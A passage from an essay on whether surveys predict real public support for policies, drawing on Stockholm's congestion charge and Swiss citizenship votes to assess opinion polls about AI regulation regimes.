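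These studies apply the tests of information and time, although 12 minutes is very short. A similar questionnaire about AI regimes would be useful but much harder to write. Experts could estimate how much a fuel cell would add to a household's energy bill, but they have no comparable figure for how much an inspectorate would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The briefing would have to report the experts' disagreements, as the University of Maryland's surveys do, and readers might become less certain as a result.

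### A road toll before and after

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging motorists to drive into or out of the inner city, in a trial that lasted about seven months. Few people had asked for it, and the mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls, but the small Green party demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government. Traffic across the inner-city boundary fell by about 22 per cent. In September the city's residents voted to keep the charge, with 53 per cent of valid votes in favour, and it became permanent in 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) tracks opinion over seven years using six surveys of between 1,600 and about 3,000 people.

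| Year | Stage | Would vote for the charge, excluding undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

Support doubled in six years. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson checked and found that this made little difference. People's answers before the trial did not predict well what they wanted later. Their answers during the trial were a good guide to how they voted, and Access Magazine (2016) reports that 54 per cent supported the experiment in the last poll of the trial, very close to the referendum result.

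Support does not seem to have risen mainly because people saw the benefits. Congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent, more than expected, but the share of people who believed that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006. By 2011 that share had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

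Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. At any given time, people who often paid the charge supported it less than people without a car did. But support fell and then rose in both groups, and among frequent payers it went from 15 to 53 per cent. Some people had probably feared problems that never occurred, such as overcrowded trains, but Eliasson doubts that this could explain such a large and lasting shift among people the charge barely affected.

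Another possibility is that people resist change in either direction. Suppose a driver would pay a charge of 20 kronor for a trip and save time worth 15 kronor, and that losses count twice as much as gains. Before the charge, the driver sees a gain of 15 and a loss of 2 × 20 = 40, and opposes it. Once the charge exists, abolishing it would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 2 × 15 = 30, so the same driver opposes abolition. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed people there in two waves to separate the possible causes of the change in attitudes (*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, 2014). They concluded that the main cause was this attachment to the status quo, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than expected.

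Eliasson prefers the explanation that people came to associate the charge with different things. Most people had no settled view of road pricing, so they borrowed one from a more familiar subject, such as the environment or taxes. During the fight over the trial, both sides treated the charge as a moral question, and even people it didn't affect turned against it. After the referendum, parties that had opposed the charge agreed to spend the revenue on a new road, and the charge became an ordinary technical measure. This explanation fits the surveys, but it is harder to test than the others, and Eliasson admits that it is partly speculative.

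Some kind of experience with congestion charging seems to have increased support. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Attitudes in those two cities resembled Stockholm's before its trial, but support in Stockholm was later much higher, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. Edinburgh held its vote before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected the proposal, according to T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. Nobody knows whether Edinburgh's residents would have come to like the charge. In Sweden, support fell slightly after the authorities revised the systems, according to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, an OECD working paper.

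To find out whether people have changed their minds, researchers need to ask for their opinion twice, because people don't reliably report the change afterwards. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents said they had become more favourable that year. When the next survey asked about the same year, only 13 per cent said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points.

Stockholm is a strong case for the test of time, but it only partly carries over to AI. A country could try a licensing system for two years and then vote on it, but it could not try a worldwide treaty this way unless other countries took part. Stockholm could switch off its charge, whereas a country that tried going without regulation could not recall AI models that people had already downloaded. Drivers could also see the streets emptying, but the main benefit of an AI inspectorate might be preventing a disaster,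 and people could never be sure that the disaster would have happened otherwise.

If attachment to the status quo was the main cause in Sweden, an AI regime might gain support by existing, even without visible benefits. People could equally become attached to having no regime, especially once they rely on products it would take away. The charge was also unpopular before it began, whereas majorities already support many AI proposals. For those proposals, the more relevant comparison may be Stockholm between 2004 and 2005, when support fell by nine points as the charge went from an idea to a definite plan.

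Eliasson also asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to overrule voters on the grounds that the voters will approve afterwards. If preferences adapt to whatever exists, later approval is weak evidence that the voters had been wrong.

### Survey answers against secret ballots

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on whether to give individual foreign residents a Swiss passport. Voters got a leaflet describing each applicant and accepted or rejected them by secret ballot. Because the leaflets contained nearly everything that voters knew about the applicants, researchers could work out how much each characteristic mattered. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants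 from the Netherlands.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto tested in 2014 whether surveys could reproduce these results (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). They recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the municipalities that had held such votes, and analysed the answers of those who said they had taken part in the votes. Each person judged ten screens of invented applicants, who differed in seven characteristics, including sex, origin, education and command of German. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five designs, which presented applicants singly or in pairs, and in a short paragraph (a vignette) or a table (a conjoint). They also gave one of the designs to students and staff at a university in Zurich. The table shows how far the estimated effects of the characteristics were from those in the real votes.

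| Design | Average error, in points | Largest error, in points | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Pairs in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Pairs in a table, must choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

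The best design almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, although the votes had taken place more than ten years earlier and respondents might have wanted to hide their prejudice. The single-paragraph design looked most like the real leaflet, but its respondents showed no clear penalty for any origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. The university sample showed no penalty for Turks or Yugoslavs, so a good design did not make up for a poorly chosen sample.

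Asking voters directly would have been far more misleading. Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) reports that in a 2008 poll, 88 per cent of Swiss voters said there should be no discrimination by country of origin in these decisions. Voters may have sincerely held that principle but not followed it when judging a particular applicant.

The surveys were much worse at predicting how many applicants would be rejected. The best design implied that voters would reject about 21 per cent of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37 per cent. Surveys can therefore show what drives a choice but still give a poor estimate of how many people will make it.

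This study is the best evidence here on the test of behaviour, and it offers a rough standard for judging Lundgren and Tallberg's results on AI regimes. They also made people choose one option from each pair, and in Switzerland that design was wrong by 4 points on average. The 12.5-point preference they found for safety is well above that error, but the 2.9-point preferences for government and for international rules are below it. The errors could be larger for AI, because the Swiss respondents had already made real decisions of this kind and were familiar with passports, whereas few people have ever voted on who should regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also used online panels instead of a random sample.

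Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real. Hainmueller and colleagues note that what people say they would pay for public goods is often a highly unreliable guide to what they would actually pay, and that surveys consistently overestimate election turnout but tend to predict the results well. An AI regime is a public good, since everyone would share its benefits whether or not they had contributed. A poll that finds people willing to pay higher prices or wait longer for new models in return for safety is therefore better evidence that they care about safety than of how much they would pay or how long they would wait.

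A comparable check for AI would need a real vote on a specific proposal, such as a local referendum on a data centre, with an official description that every voter receives. Researchers could survey the town beforehand, randomly varying the safeguards and number of jobs in the description, then use the answers to predict the vote on the actual proposal and compare the prediction with the result. This would test predictions about a building in people's own town, which they can picture much more easily than an international inspectorate.
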